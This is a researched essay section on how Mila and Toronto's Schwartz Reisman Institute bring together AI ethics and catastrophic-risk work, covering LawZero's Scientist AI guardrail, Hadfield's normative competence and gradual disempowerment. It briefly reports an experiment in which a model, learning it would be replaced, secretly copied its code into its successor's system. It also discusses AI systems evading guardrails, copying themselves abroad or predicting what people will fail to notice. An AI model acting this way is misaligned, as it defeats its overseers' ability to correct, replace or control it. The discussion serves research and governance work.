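Yoshua Bengio founded Mila, in Montreal, and was its scientific director until March 2025. For years he supported its work on discrimination and rights, but in 2023 he made catastrophic risk his priority, and in 2025 he launched a separate non-profit, LawZero, to work on it. If a leader's priorities decide what an institute studies, Mila's research should have shifted toward catastrophic risk too.

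### The responsible-AI tradition

Mila's best-known early work on AI ethics is the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, which it created with the Université de Montréal, according to Mila's *Responsible AI*. The philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac, now an associate member of Mila, led the project. The organisers presented a first draft in November 2017 and spent much of 2018 discussing it with more than 500 people, both experts and members of the public, at public libraries and in longer workshops. They gave participants short stories about AI in 2025, set in places such as schools, hospitals and courts, and asked what ethical problems the stories raised and what rules might help.

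The final version, from December 2018, has ten principles: well-being, autonomy, privacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development. Most deal with harm to people alive now. Under the equity principle, for example, AI should not create or reinforce discrimination. The prudence principle comes closest to catastrophic risk. Under it, developers should anticipate harmful uses of their work and restrict access to an algorithm when misuse is likely and would endanger public safety. Existential-risk researchers later made much the same argument against releasing powerful models openly.

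In 2023 Mila and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, published *Missing Links in AI Governance*, a book of essays on subjects such as AI's effects on Indigenous communities and the absence of poorer countries from decisions about AI. In these years Bengio also co-wrote an essay on governance with Benjamin Prud'homme, now a Mila vice-president, and three others. The essay criticised governments for concentrating on either economic growth or the risk of rights violations, according to a summary in *Yoshua Bengio*, a profile by Obvia, a Quebec network that studies AI's effects on society.

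Golnoosh Farnadi, a computer scientist at McGill, runs Mila's Equal Lab, which looks for ways to reduce algorithmic bias in fields such as health care and finance. One of Farnadi's papers is about influence maximisation, the problem of picking a few people in a network so that news they pass on reaches as many others as possible. A health agency with 50 places on a training course might use influence maximisation to choose the trainees. The usual method favours people with many contacts, who may nearly all belong to the majority group, so a minority might never hear the agency's advice.

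Farnadi and two co-authors wrote the problem as an integer programme, which is a set of yes-or-no choices, a formula to maximise and linear limits on the choices. The agency can add a limit that requires the advice to reach, say, at least 30% of every group, and ordinary optimisation software will search for the best choice that meets it. Someone with a different idea of fairness can change the limits or the formula and keep the same method.

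Another group at Mila and McGill, including Shalaleh Rismani and AJung Moon, examined nearly 800 measures of AI's social and ethical effects. According to *Leading in a New Era*, Mila's impact report for 2024–25, most of the measures are about fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and they usually test a model or its output rather than how the parts of a whole system combine to cause harm. Safety researchers have a similar problem with AI agents, since a model that gives acceptable answers in a test may still do damage once it has access to email and a bank account.

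### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio described his turn to catastrophic risk in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023. He had started research in 1986 and for most of his career thought of it as "a pure pursuit of knowledge", far from any practical use. When companies began to use deep learning on a large scale, he thought more about its effects on society, and counts the Declaration, the UNESCO book and his own research on bias among the results. He also led a working group on responsible AI for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, from 2020 to 2022.

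Bengio already knew the argument about losing control of AI from a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. He understood it but went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He set the argument aside partly because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away and the systems in his laboratory seemed too incompetent to be a threat. He also thought that it would be hard to design safeguards for future systems that would probably work quite differently, and that society would enjoy great benefits long before the danger arrived.

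ChatGPT undermined these reasons. When it came out in late 2022, he looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more. GPT-4 then seemed to reason better, although its developers had probably changed little except the scale of training. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He also accepted Geoffrey Hinton's argument that human-level systems would soon surpass people, because computers can share what they learn far faster than people can by talking.

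He also reasoned that a user with little skill or money could retrain an innocuous model for harm, or turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on the internet. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable". He signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, the letter that Timnit Gebru and her co-authors criticised for its hype.

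Bengio's estimate of 5 to 20 years was a personal judgement, and he admitted that nobody had the statistics or models to settle it. He argued for acting anyway, because although scientists should avoid unsupported claims, decision-makers should take precautions against a possible disaster. He also thought researchers found the danger hard to accept because it threatened their belief that their work was good. That may be true, but it is not evidence of how large the danger is, and he said his own thinking was probably biased too.

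Mila's researchers disagreed in public in the same year that Bengio, its director, changed his mind. The *Noema* essay against prioritising extinction risk had four authors, three of whom work at Mila. Bengio did not say that he had been wrong to worry about discrimination. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he mentioned his earlier concerns about bias and the concentration of power, and warned readers that he was "not an ethics expert".

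### Alan Chan and agentic systems

At least one Mila student was combining the two fields before the institute's director turned to catastrophic risk. Alan Chan was doing a doctorate in machine learning when, in February 2023, he and his colleagues released *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik et al., 2023). The paper brought AI agents to the attention of researchers on fairness and accountability, and the team presented it that June at the main conference on those subjects.

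Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. An algorithmic system has more of it the more it has of these four characteristics, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
- **Goal-directedness:** it behaves as if its designers had built it to achieve a measurable objective.
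- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another over a long period.

Someone who reviews scientific literature with a search engine still has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the summary. A more agentic system would take only the topic and do the rest, so the person would no longer decide which papers mattered. A factory robot may run for months without an operator but still have little agency, because it only repeats fixed movements inside the factory.

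Chan and colleagues argued that people remain responsible for systems described as "agents", much as an employer can be liable for carelessly hiring someone who then hurts others. This answered a likely objection from ethics scholars, that the term lets companies avoid responsibility. They argued that denying that systems can have agency would be more dangerous, because people would then fail to notice when they were giving up their own. Their list of expected harms combines the concerns of both fields, including slow damage to marginalised groups, the loss of collective control over decisions, and the concentration of extreme power in a few hands.

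The paper had 22 authors, four of them from Mila and 14 from Cambridge, including John Burden of CSER. From Mila, Rebecca Salganik, who studied fairness in recommendation systems, did much of the writing, and Rismani also contributed. The paper is a good example of joint work, but Chan, David Krueger (then at Cambridge) and Tegan Maharaj (then at Toronto) set its direction, and only Chan was at Mila. The collaboration therefore owed at least as much to personal contacts between universities as to Mila.

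Chan worried about extinction as well. In the Future of Life Institute's *Alan Chan*, a statement from the same period at Mila, he put the chance of artificial general intelligence before 2035 at over 30% and thought no alignment method would be ready by then. He hoped that tests for behaviour such as deception would provide "warning shots" that alarmed policymakers in time. He and Jan Brauner later wrote the *Time* essay on the common causes of present harms and extinction risk.

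Chan finished the doctorate under Krueger and Nicolas Le Roux and, according to the MATS page *Alan Chan*, became a research fellow at the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside Oxford's FHI. The move fits sceptics' expectation that someone who works in both fields will end up in the one that offers jobs, but GovAI still listed "bridging AI safety and AI ethics" among his interests.

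### What moved inside Mila

Mila has not published how many students changed topic after 2023, so the evidence comes from the people and projects around Bengio. He thanked 15 people for help with the August 2023 essay, including Krueger, Mila's chief executive Valérie Pisano and the safety researcher Sören Mindermann. Mindermann and Adam Oberman, a McGill mathematician on Mila's faculty, later co-wrote with him the plan for Scientist AI, which became LawZero's main project. Krueger and Maharaj, who both work on safety, have since taken posts in Montreal and become core members of Mila, though other universities might have hired them for their research anyway.

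Mila also attracted funding for AI safety, mostly for Bengio's own activities. It reported nearly $2 million in donations over a year for his work on AI safety and public policy. In May 2025 Britain gave Mila a £720,000 contract to find and recruit the experts for the next International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025)). Canada's AI Safety Institute gave $100,000 each to ten research projects, including Bengio's study of the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, according to iNFOnews.ca's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*.

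Some of Mila's responsible-AI people took part, and the clearest cases are in law and policy. Catherine Régis, a professor of health law who writes about human rights and AI, became co-chair of the research programme at Canada's AI Safety Institute. Prud'homme, who writes about equality in AI, became Mila's vice-president for policy, safety and global affairs. His job is close to a shared appointment, though it is an executive rather than a research post. Mila also joined Obvia and IVADO, a Montreal research consortium, in inviting academics to discuss major AI risks with Bengio and a multidisciplinary panel.

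Mila's institutional publications seem to have kept much the same focus after its director turned to catastrophic risk. In October 2025 its *Insights* page carried seven essays from the previous year and a half. Two were by Régis, on human rights and inclusive governance, one was by Prud'homme on equality and another was on AI literacy. The other three were about computing and applied science, and none of the seven was about catastrophic risk. In November 2024 Mila also helped publish a report on gender equality in AI that drew on consultations with more than 200 people from over 50 countries.

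### The Manhattan Declaration

Bengio's most visible attempt to bring the two fields together was the Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence, which he sponsored with Alondra Nelson. Nelson had criticised the technical view of AI safety in *Science* a year earlier. They presented the declaration, which has ten principles and 21 signatories, on 22 September 2024 after a meeting at UN headquarters in New York.

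The text Mila published covers the priorities of both fields. Its second principle commits signatories to research on alignment and to reducing "both ongoing harms and anticipated risks". The third requires every stage of building and using AI to safeguard rights, privacy and fairness. The tenth commits signatories to considering major global risks and future generations without discounting present harm.

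The signatories were just as mixed. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, signed alongside Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation that tests AI for social harms, and Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics. People who disagree about the probability of extinction can all sign a text like this, as Stix and Maas proposed. But Stix and Maas also warned about vague agreements, and this one contains no test, deadline or budget, so a signatory could spend everything on one field and still claim to be considering the other.

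Nelson was at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and Bengio and Prud'homme were the only signatories from Mila. Bengio again worked with a partner from outside Mila when he later co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner. They published the panel's first report in July 2026, with contributions from other Mila members.

### Why LawZero is a separate organisation

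On 28 March 2025 Bengio stepped down as Mila's scientific director and moved to the role of founder and scientific advisor. In Mila's announcement (2025), he said that his work on AI safety took a lot of time and was "difficult to reconcile with the administrative obligations" of the job. He gave up the scientific directorship of IVADO in the same week. He kept his professorship, his seat on Mila's scientific council and dozens of students.

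A lack of time explains why he left a management job, but not why he started a new organisation. According to its launch statement of 3 June (LawZero, 2025), LawZero was set up as a non-profit to protect its research from market and government pressures, which could compromise safety, and to put safety ahead of commercial goals.

Neither statement includes Mila among those pressures, and LawZero criticised the companies building the most advanced models. Still, Mila cannot easily ignore markets. In 2025 it had 176 partner organisations and had supported 53 start-ups founded by its researchers. Governments also fund much of its work. Quebec announced a grant of C$36 million in February 2026.

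LawZero's practical need for a large paid staff may have mattered as much as these principles. It wants to build a working system, while most of Mila's research is done by professors and students, who need theses and papers. LawZero started with more than 15 researchers and had about 40 staff by July 2026. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), its executive director, Sam Ramadori, said it could grow to 100 within a year and eventually to well over 300.

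A separate organisation also gave donors a simpler way to pay for safety research. According to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025), LawZero had $30 million at launch from backers including Tallinn and one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisations. That was about C$41 million, more than Quebec's 2026 grant to all of Mila. If the donors had given it to Mila for research on catastrophic risk, ethicists there might reasonably have feared losing influence. Funding LawZero instead reduced that danger, but a Mila director who might have asked for joint projects had no say over the money.

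LawZero's stated targets are algorithmic bias, intentional misuse and loss of human control, so on paper it serves both fields. Bengio, in *Introducing LawZero*, explains the method, Scientist AI, which works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers train a model to explain and predict the world. It treats what people write as evidence of what they said, which may be false.
2. The model has no goals of its own and no memory between questions. For any statement, it estimates the probability that the statement is true, given other statements.
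3. Before some other company's AI agent acts, the model estimates how likely the action is to cause harm.
4. A guardrail blocks the action if that probability is too high.

If the agent is about to reject a family's loan application, Scientist AI might accurately estimate that people from the family's district get fewer loans, but someone has to decide whether the difference counts as harm and how much of it to tolerate. Farnadi's field has studied such decisions for years. Neither launch document explains how LawZero will make them, or how Scientist AI will reduce bias in particular. Both discuss deception and self-preservation more than bias. Bengio's post describes an experiment in which a model learned that it was about to be replaced and secretly put its code into the system that would run the new version.

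In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that his optimism about the approach had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Others complained that he was overlooking harm that had already happened. According to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, the journalist Alex Reisner noted that Bengio had warned of future political misuse of AI without mentioning the fake videos already affecting public debate, and had said little of substance about chatbots and mental health.

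LawZero works on the second floor of Mila's headquarters, and Mila is its operating partner. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, moved there from Mila in late 2025. LawZero is also closer to governments and markets than its launch statement suggests, because Ramadori was seeking federal money in 2026 and the staff hope to combine their tools with commercial models, such as those from Toronto's Cohere.

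### Mila under a new director

Hugo Larochelle became scientific director on 2 September 2025, after Laurent Charlin had filled in for five months. Larochelle is a former doctoral student of Bengio's and had led Google's AI laboratory in Montreal. He told BetaKit that he wanted to maintain research quality, help researchers commercialise their work and support start-ups (*New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*). He also wants machine-learning researchers to work with people from fields such as ecology and medicine, an aim he calls "AI and x" (Hemmadi, 2025, *Mila's Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won't*).

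Larochelle helps decide who may join Mila and encourages its members to collaborate, so he has some of the powers that a shared institute needs. The two interviews suggest he will use these powers mainly for health, the environment and business. As of December 2026, Mila's six strategic priorities include responsible AI, but safety is not a separate priority.

Mila treats alignment as part of responsible AI. Its responsible AI page lists the alignment and control of AI systems alongside work on bias and privacy, and the featured publications include Farnadi's paper on influence and a 2024 paper on extreme AI risks by Bengio, Krueger and others. But the page gives little indication of who works on what, because it names more than 90 researchers, nearly half as many as the 197 faculty members Mila had in 2025, and includes an astrophysicist.

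The table shows Mila's main programmes on safety and responsible AI, with the people and sums it has made public.

| Programme | What it does | People and money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Studio | Builds and tests safeguards for chatbots and does research on alignment | Led by Simona Gandrabur, with federal money for AI safety |
| Responsible AI Advisory | Looks for possible harm from clients' AI products | Clients include the city of Vaudreuil-Dorion |
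| AI Policy Fellowship | Six-month projects with Mila researchers | 13 fellows in the first group, from August 2025 |
| Summer School in Responsible AI and Human Rights | Five days of classes and group projects | In Mexico City in May 2026, with IVADO and a Mexican research centre |
| International AI Safety Report | Recruits the experts who write it | £720,000 from Britain, for work up to March 2026 |

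The AI Safety Studio may be the best example of the two fields meeting at Mila. Mila (2025) launched it on 10 October, and its first task was to stop chatbots from encouraging young people to harm themselves. The studio is developing filters that detect dangerous conversations and direct users to public health services, along with tests that follow a model over several conversational turns. It also needs advice from psychologists, teachers and lawmakers, and Gandrabur described AI safety as a social and ethical challenge as much as a technical one.

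The studio's filters address a present harm to young people, but LawZero's short-term plan for controlling agents also uses a safeguard outside the model that watches what it does and blocks dangerous output. The two groups could share methods for testing whether such a safeguard works when a user, or the model itself, tries to get round it. However, the filters would not stop a model from pursuing its own goals, so the studio's success with teenagers would be weak evidence that the larger problem can be solved.

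Mila built on this choice of subject in 2026, when it agreed to develop open-source safety tools with ROOST, a non-profit that works on online safety, again starting with young people. A planned laboratory at Mila for Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, with AI safety as one of its themes, may bring in more technical research. Ottawa's June 2026 AI strategy included $50 million for the national AI Safety Institute and about 70 more research chairs across the country, according to BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. Mila's researchers in any field can compete for some of that money.

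Gandrabur has also chaired a panel with Iulian Serban, a research director at LawZero, so the studio and Bengio's team are in contact. There is less sign of contact between LawZero and Farnadi's group. People in Montreal have noticed such gaps. *Quel rôle pour Montréal en sûreté de l'IA?*, the invitation to a local event on safety, ethics and governance, lists Mila, LawZero, IVADO, Obvia and several others and asks whether they form a community or are "just co-located".

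## Toronto: alignment treated as a question of law and institutions

The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI), at the University of Toronto, started from a problem that existential-risk and AI ethics researchers could both work on, whereas Cambridge joined two existing centres and Mila added safety projects to an institute that already worked on responsible AI. SRI's first director, Gillian Hadfield, trained in law and economics and thinks of alignment as fitting AI systems into the rules and institutions that people already live by. On this view, software that discriminates and a machine that runs out of control both break rules that the people around them expect everyone to follow.

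The C$100 million gift behind SRI came from Gerald Schwartz, who ran the private equity firm Onex, and Heather Reisman, who ran the bookshop chain Indigo. It was the largest donation in the university's history, according to U of T News' *Landmark $100-million gift to the University of Toronto*. The university has not published how the money was split between the institute and the new building. The couple said they gave it because Toronto was probably the best place in the world to study technology's effects on people's lives, so they gave no sign of favouring either existential-risk or AI ethics research.

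Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Schwartz Reisman Institute appoints inaugural director* (2019) quotes Hadfield's aim as a world that is "better, safer, kinder, fairer for us all". Safety and fairness are the main concerns of existential-risk and AI ethics research respectively, and her theory of alignment is an attempt to connect them.

### Shared judgements instead of a list of values

Developers usually align a language model by asking people which of two answers they prefer and training the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Some developers also write a list of principles, often called a constitution, and train the model to follow it. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that both methods treat values as things that already exist, in people's heads or in documents, which engineers can extract and install. Her alternative runs as follows:

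1. People do well in groups because they cooperate. Someone can spend the day fetching water only if they trust the person picking berries to share them.
2. That trust depends on shared judgements about what is acceptable. Even people whom an offence did not hurt help to enforce these judgements, for example by criticising the offender.
3. Groups need ways to settle doubtful cases. An argument round the fire can do this, and so can a council of elders or a supreme court. Hadfield calls all of these institutions.
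4. The judgements differ between groups and keep changing, as ideas about wearing masks did during the Covid-19 pandemic. A fixed list of values soon goes out of date.
5. An AI system that works among people therefore has to find out what a particular group accepts at the time, partly by noticing what its members punish.

Hadfield calls this last ability "normative competence". She thinks nearly everyone has it, since a person new to a community can work out its rules by watching. Someone in her audience pointed out that people have a mental model of their society's norms, which developers could presumably extract. Hadfield agreed that an AI system would need such a model, but said it would also have to keep watching because norms change.

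Her main example comes from the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room gets very good at it, but knocks over a vase that appears in its path because nothing in its training concerned vases. A person paid a dollar a box to do the same job would walk round the vase, even though their contract doesn't mention vases either. The worker reads an unwritten term into the contract by imagining how others would react. The employer might withhold the cost of the damage or fire them, and other people might think them an idiot and stop recommending them for jobs. An engineer could give the robot a penalty for breaking vases, but would then have to think of everything else that might turn up.

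A rule about fairness can fail in the same way. If developers teach an image generator that it is bad to draw only white men, it may apply the rule to a request for German soldiers in 1943. Hadfield thinks a human illustrator would either have a good reason for drawing the soldiers that way or ask what the picture was for. It might be for a history lecture or a stage show with deliberately mixed casting.

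Hadfield's group has been testing parts of the theory on simulated societies. In one project, an agent built on a language model joins an established group of agents, with instructions to pay attention to what the others punish. The researchers compare it with a newcomer that lacks those instructions to see which is better at discovering whose rulings the group really follows. They also compare how well the two spot what Hadfield calls "silly rules", arbitrary rules that do nobody any direct good but help to keep the system of enforcement going. She reported no results in the talk, and acknowledged that ordinary agents might manage without the instructions.

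She also thinks AI agents may need new institutions, because courts are too slow for them and hard to consult. For instance, before acting, an agent might query an online service to find out whether a community would accept the action. To keep people in charge of the answers, she suggests using something like juries of ordinary citizens in the alignment process.

### Unjust rules and powerful machines

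AI ethics scholars could object that communities often punish the wrong things. Suppose the letting agents in a town refuse to show flats to families from one ethnic group, and shun any colleague who won't go along. The law forbids this, but nobody enforces it. An AI agent that learned the rules from what people punish might discriminate too.

Hadfield accepts that there are terrible value systems, but calls this "the human problem". In her view, it is undemocratic for researchers to pick the good values and install them, and the result would not be robust anyway. She has a point about who should choose. But in the town with the letting agents, somebody still has to decide whether the system follows the statute or the local custom, and its builders will if nobody else does.

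The main objection from existential-risk research is that the theory barely covers systems that can escape their institutions. The worker with the boxes is careful partly because an employer can withhold pay. A system that could copy itself to computers in other countries, or keep its resources despite a court order, would be much harder to punish. Normative competence might even make it more dangerous, because a system that accurately predicts what people will punish can also predict what they will fail to notice.

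Hadfield did not answer this objection directly in the talk. She came closest when she distinguished between following institutions and taking part in them. An AI agent that must obey the law need not vote or sit on a jury, and she expects human institutions to provide the control for a long time. She also wants governments to register AI agents so officials can trace each one to a person or company. This would help while the authorities still had some power over the system or its owner. She was not sure that releasing such agents was a good idea.

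Hadfield's account of enforcement may contain another partial answer. In it, everyone in a group punishes offenders and also punishes those who let offenders off. If companies' agents refused to trade with a system that broke the rules, it might lose access to computing power and money even if no court could reach it. That protection would disappear once the system no longer needed trading partners.

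Hadfield's proposals for the most dangerous systems are ordinary regulation. According to the University of Toronto's *What Now?*, she proposed a national registry of large models in a podcast episode with the safety researcher Roger Grosse. Companies would tell the government what they were building, what data they were using and what the model could do. Her publications also include two 2024 papers in *Science* on extreme risks and the regulation of advanced agents, both written with Yoshua Bengio and others. She seems to regard normative competence as a way to make AI systems behave well in a working society, and law as the way to stop people from building systems that could overwhelm it.

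### From a legal scholar to safety researchers

Hadfield stepped down as director at the end of 2023, and Kelly Lyons, a professor of information, ran the institute for six months. David Lie, a computer security expert, took over in July 2024 for a four-year term. The university also split Hadfield's chair into two five-year chairs and gave them to Grosse and David Duvenaud, computer scientists known for their work on AI safety.

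In the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*, Lie said that a top priority was to make SRI and the university the main place in Canada, and perhaps the world, for AI safety research. He thought that AI systems might behave in unexpected ways and that cybersecurity tools would be critical in dealing with this. Grosse was the most explicit about catastrophic risk and was excited to work on it in an interdisciplinary community. Duvenaud wanted SRI to be a "centre of gravity" where academics, companies and officials met, so that its members would have credibility when governments needed advice.

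The change had begun before they arrived. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024), Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist and associate director, prepared the institute for an "increasingly targeted focus" on AI safety. Duvenaud's influence may have grown since. LawZero's *David Duvenaud* lists him as a co-director of SRI, although the programme for the institute's May 2026 conference still lists Lie as the director.

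Ethicists who worry about corporate influence might have disliked both the old arrangement and the new one. Hadfield was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, which covers almost all her time as director. Grosse and Duvenaud were both working with Anthropic when the university appointed them, though Duvenaud left the company that October. Such jobs give researchers access to systems that universities cannot afford to build, but also a reason to be less critical of an employer.

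SRI's leaders moved towards catastrophic risk, but many of its members did not. Lisa Austin, a privacy scholar who had worked with Lie on data trusts and safe ways to share data, returned as an associate director in 2024. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's happening*, members had 13 papers accepted in 2026 at the main conference on fairness and accountability, and 24 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The ICML papers cover clinical AI and legal compliance as well as safety. Twenty-two members also presented work at a meeting on the social study of science, on topics including labour, care and surveillance. These numbers would probably be smaller if the arrival of Lie, Grosse and Duvenaud had displaced research on present harms.

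The chairs also provide too little money to take over an institute. Duvenaud's CV lists his at C$500,000, or C$100,000 a year if he spreads it over the full term. In 2026 he renewed a separate C$750,000 chair from the research organisation CIFAR.

### Gradual disempowerment

Duvenaud's best-known argument about catastrophic risk relies on social institutions as much as Hadfield's theory does. In early 2025 he, David Krueger, Jan Kulveit and three others released a paper on what they call gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud gave a keynote on it at SRI's conference that May.

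Duvenaud describes a risk that people could lose control to AI slowly, without any system attacking them, rather than in the more familiar sudden takeover. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's 2025 conference programme, *Absolutely Interdisciplinary*, outlines the argument. People influence the economy, the state and their culture deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these systems have always needed human work and thought. A government that depends on income tax, for example, has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed, whoever wins the election.

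If AI does most of the work, governments and companies have less reason to look after people. A government that raised its revenue from automated companies would lose little when its citizens fell ill. Companies and states that already pursue goals at odds with people's interests would do so more efficiently. The effects could also spread, because economic power influences politics and culture, which in turn influence the economy. Eventually people might be unable to regain their influence, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

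Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, introduced this as a danger that could remain even if researchers solved the alignment problem. Duvenaud gave the example of a society where people live on a basic income from the state. Their only way to get richer would be to campaign for larger payments to their own group, so many would feel forced to become full-time activists. The resources that supported them could instead run millions of virtual beings that seemed more sympathetic, and spending those resources on humans might come to look irresponsible.

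The argument depends on the assumption that people who are no longer useful will lose their power, which is not obvious. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court their votes. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work and taxes, and nobody has seen a state that could do without both. The argument also gives no date or probability, so it is hard to judge how much effort the problem deserves compared with a sudden loss of control.

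Gradual disempowerment suits a shared institute particularly well because its early stages consist of problems AI ethics researchers already study, such as job losses and the growing power of a few companies. Some of it may also be measurable now. *Who's in charge?*, a 2026 paper that Duvenaud co-wrote, looks for patterns of disempowerment in people's actual use of language models. An ethicist could do this kind of research without accepting any forecast that human influence will end.

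Duvenaud's argument also challenges Hadfield, who wants AI systems to follow human institutions. After her talk, a questioner raised a similar worry that institutions might become less tied to people if AI systems did more of the work inside them. Historical research, the questioner said, seemed to suggest that institutions had often harmed human welfare after technology made them less dependent on the population. Hadfield replied that alignment with institutions did not require AI to take part in running them. But she agreed that companies, which the law treats as persons, had gained too much influence over politics. She suspected that AI agents would eventually get legal personhood too, because suing an agent would be easier than finding its owner. Agents might then want representation. She regarded these as choices for society, not consequences of her theory. Duvenaud's argument implies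 that competition could make those choices very hard to refuse.

### Who meets whom

This common ground brought people together at SRI's annual conference, Absolutely Interdisciplinary. In June 2023, under Hadfield, the programme mostly dealt with cooperation, values, work and creativity. The opening speaker was Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who co-wrote the *Noema* essay against prioritising extinction risk. He then joined Hadfield and the AI researcher Richard Sutton to discuss whether AI should always follow human values, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2023*.

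The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2024* lists a session on catastrophic risk. Grosse explained how a developer might build a "safety case", an argument with evidence that a model does not pose such a risk, partly by tracing the model's behaviour to particular training examples. In a separate session that day, Hadfield and the philosopher Peter Railton discussed whether normative competence differs from moral competence.

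The 2025 conference went furthest in combining existential-risk and ethics research. Besides Duvenaud's keynote, it had a session on governing the most advanced systems with Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote *AI Safety for Everyone*, and another on who is responsible when an AI agent makes a harmful decision. The Schwartz Reisman Institute again advertised governance, risk and safety as the themes of *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2026*, but the conference had no session devoted to catastrophic risk, and neither Duvenaud nor Grosse was on the list of speakers. The journalist Kashmir Hill opened it with a talk on people's relationships with chatbots.

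The table compares the last two conferences with three other events that SRI organised or supported.

| Event | Main subjects | Some of the people | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference, May 2025 | Advanced AI, responsibility for agents, gradual disempowerment | Duvenaud, Grosse, Kasirzadeh, McIlraith, Karina Vold | Both |
| Post-AGI workshop, July 2025 | How people could fare after artificial general intelligence | Duvenaud, Joe Carlsmith, Richard Ngo | Existential risk |
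| Karen Hao's lecture, March 2026 | Power and accountability in the AI industry | Hao, Nathalie Smuha | AI ethics |
| Graduate fellows' workshop, April 2026 | Fairness, privacy, expertise, runaway AI | Rafael Grohmann, Zhijing Jin, Peter Lewis | Both |
| Conference, May 2026 | Chatbot companions, AI minds, trust, misinformation | Hill, Beth Coleman, Lie, McIlraith, Vold | AI ethics |

Only three of the speakers, moderators and organisers named in the programmes appear at more than one of these events. Duvenaud was at the first two, and McIlraith and Vold were at both conferences. Nobody from the Post-AGI workshop is on any of the three programmes for 2026. The programmes do not list the audience, so some people may have attended every event.

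Some separation was inevitable, because the Post-AGI workshop ran alongside ICML in Vancouver. Duvenaud organised it with Kulveit, Nora Ammann and Raymond Douglas (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). All four co-wrote the disempowerment paper. Still, the speakers came from several disciplines. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, argued that competition over technology can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell of GovAI responded with a mathematical model in which, if only two states compete, a stable outcome can preserve citizens' welfare. Kirthana Singh Khurana, a law scholar at the University of British Columbia, compared aligning AI with making companies serve the public, a topic close to Hadfield's interests.

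In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible future in which AI surpassed people and still respected their interests, and that he wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise predictions. He hoped the workshop would make people realise that there was no plan, but worried that it would look as if experts had the situation under control. The next workshop, planned for December 2025, had a wider list of speakers, including Kasirzadeh and the DeepMind ethicist Iason Gabriel.

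Hao's lecture drew on *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, and covered the costs of developing AI so quickly, including damage to democratic norms. Smuha, a law professor at Toronto, moderated. *Deprogramming ourselves from the cult of OpenAI* (2026), an account in the student newspaper The Varsity, begins with the "cult-like vocabulary" that surrounds ChatGPT. Duvenaud and Hao both think AI is moving power away from ordinary people. Hao blames companies and wants to hold them accountable, while Duvenaud fears that competition would weaken people's influence even if every company behaved well.

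The graduate fellows mixed the subjects more. At the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Graduate Workshop 2026*, Grohmann, who studies digital labour and workers' organising, was in a different session from Jin, who works on AI safety. But Jin's session also included Lewis, who works on trust and bias, and Vanessa Richter, who studies how people imagine technology. They were to discuss both today's institutions and the possibility of runaway AI or gradual disempowerment. One moderator came from computer science and the other from the Faculty of Information. Of the three 2026 events in the table, the workshop came closest to a joint project.

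Earlier fellows had tried something similar. In *Achieving alignment*, a 2023 U of T News interview, the doctoral student Michael Zhang treated biased bail decisions and AI systems that seize resources as parts of one alignment problem. But Zhang defined alignment as making AI do what people intend, which is narrower than Hadfield's definition. The next year, Zhang and four other fellows ran a session on weapons. They pointed out that much writing on alignment assumes AI should do no harm, but armies already use systems whose purpose is to harm people.

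SRI's seminars also cover both subjects within a term. In October 2025 Duvenaud spoke about testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, and a week later the law professor Peter Salib explained how giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property might reduce the risk of a catastrophic conflict with people. Two weeks after that, Lucy Suchman criticised the military thinking behind much AI development. The first five seminars of autumn 2026 were on privacy, governance, machine understanding, technology-enabled abuse and fairness, and none was mainly about catastrophic risk.

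### After Hadfield

Hadfield is now Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of AI Alignment and Governance at Johns Hopkins University. She holds the post in both the school of government and the computer science department, according to the Vector Institute's *Gillian K. Hadfield*. In Toronto she keeps a "status only" professorship, a title without a regular job, and remains an SRI affiliate.

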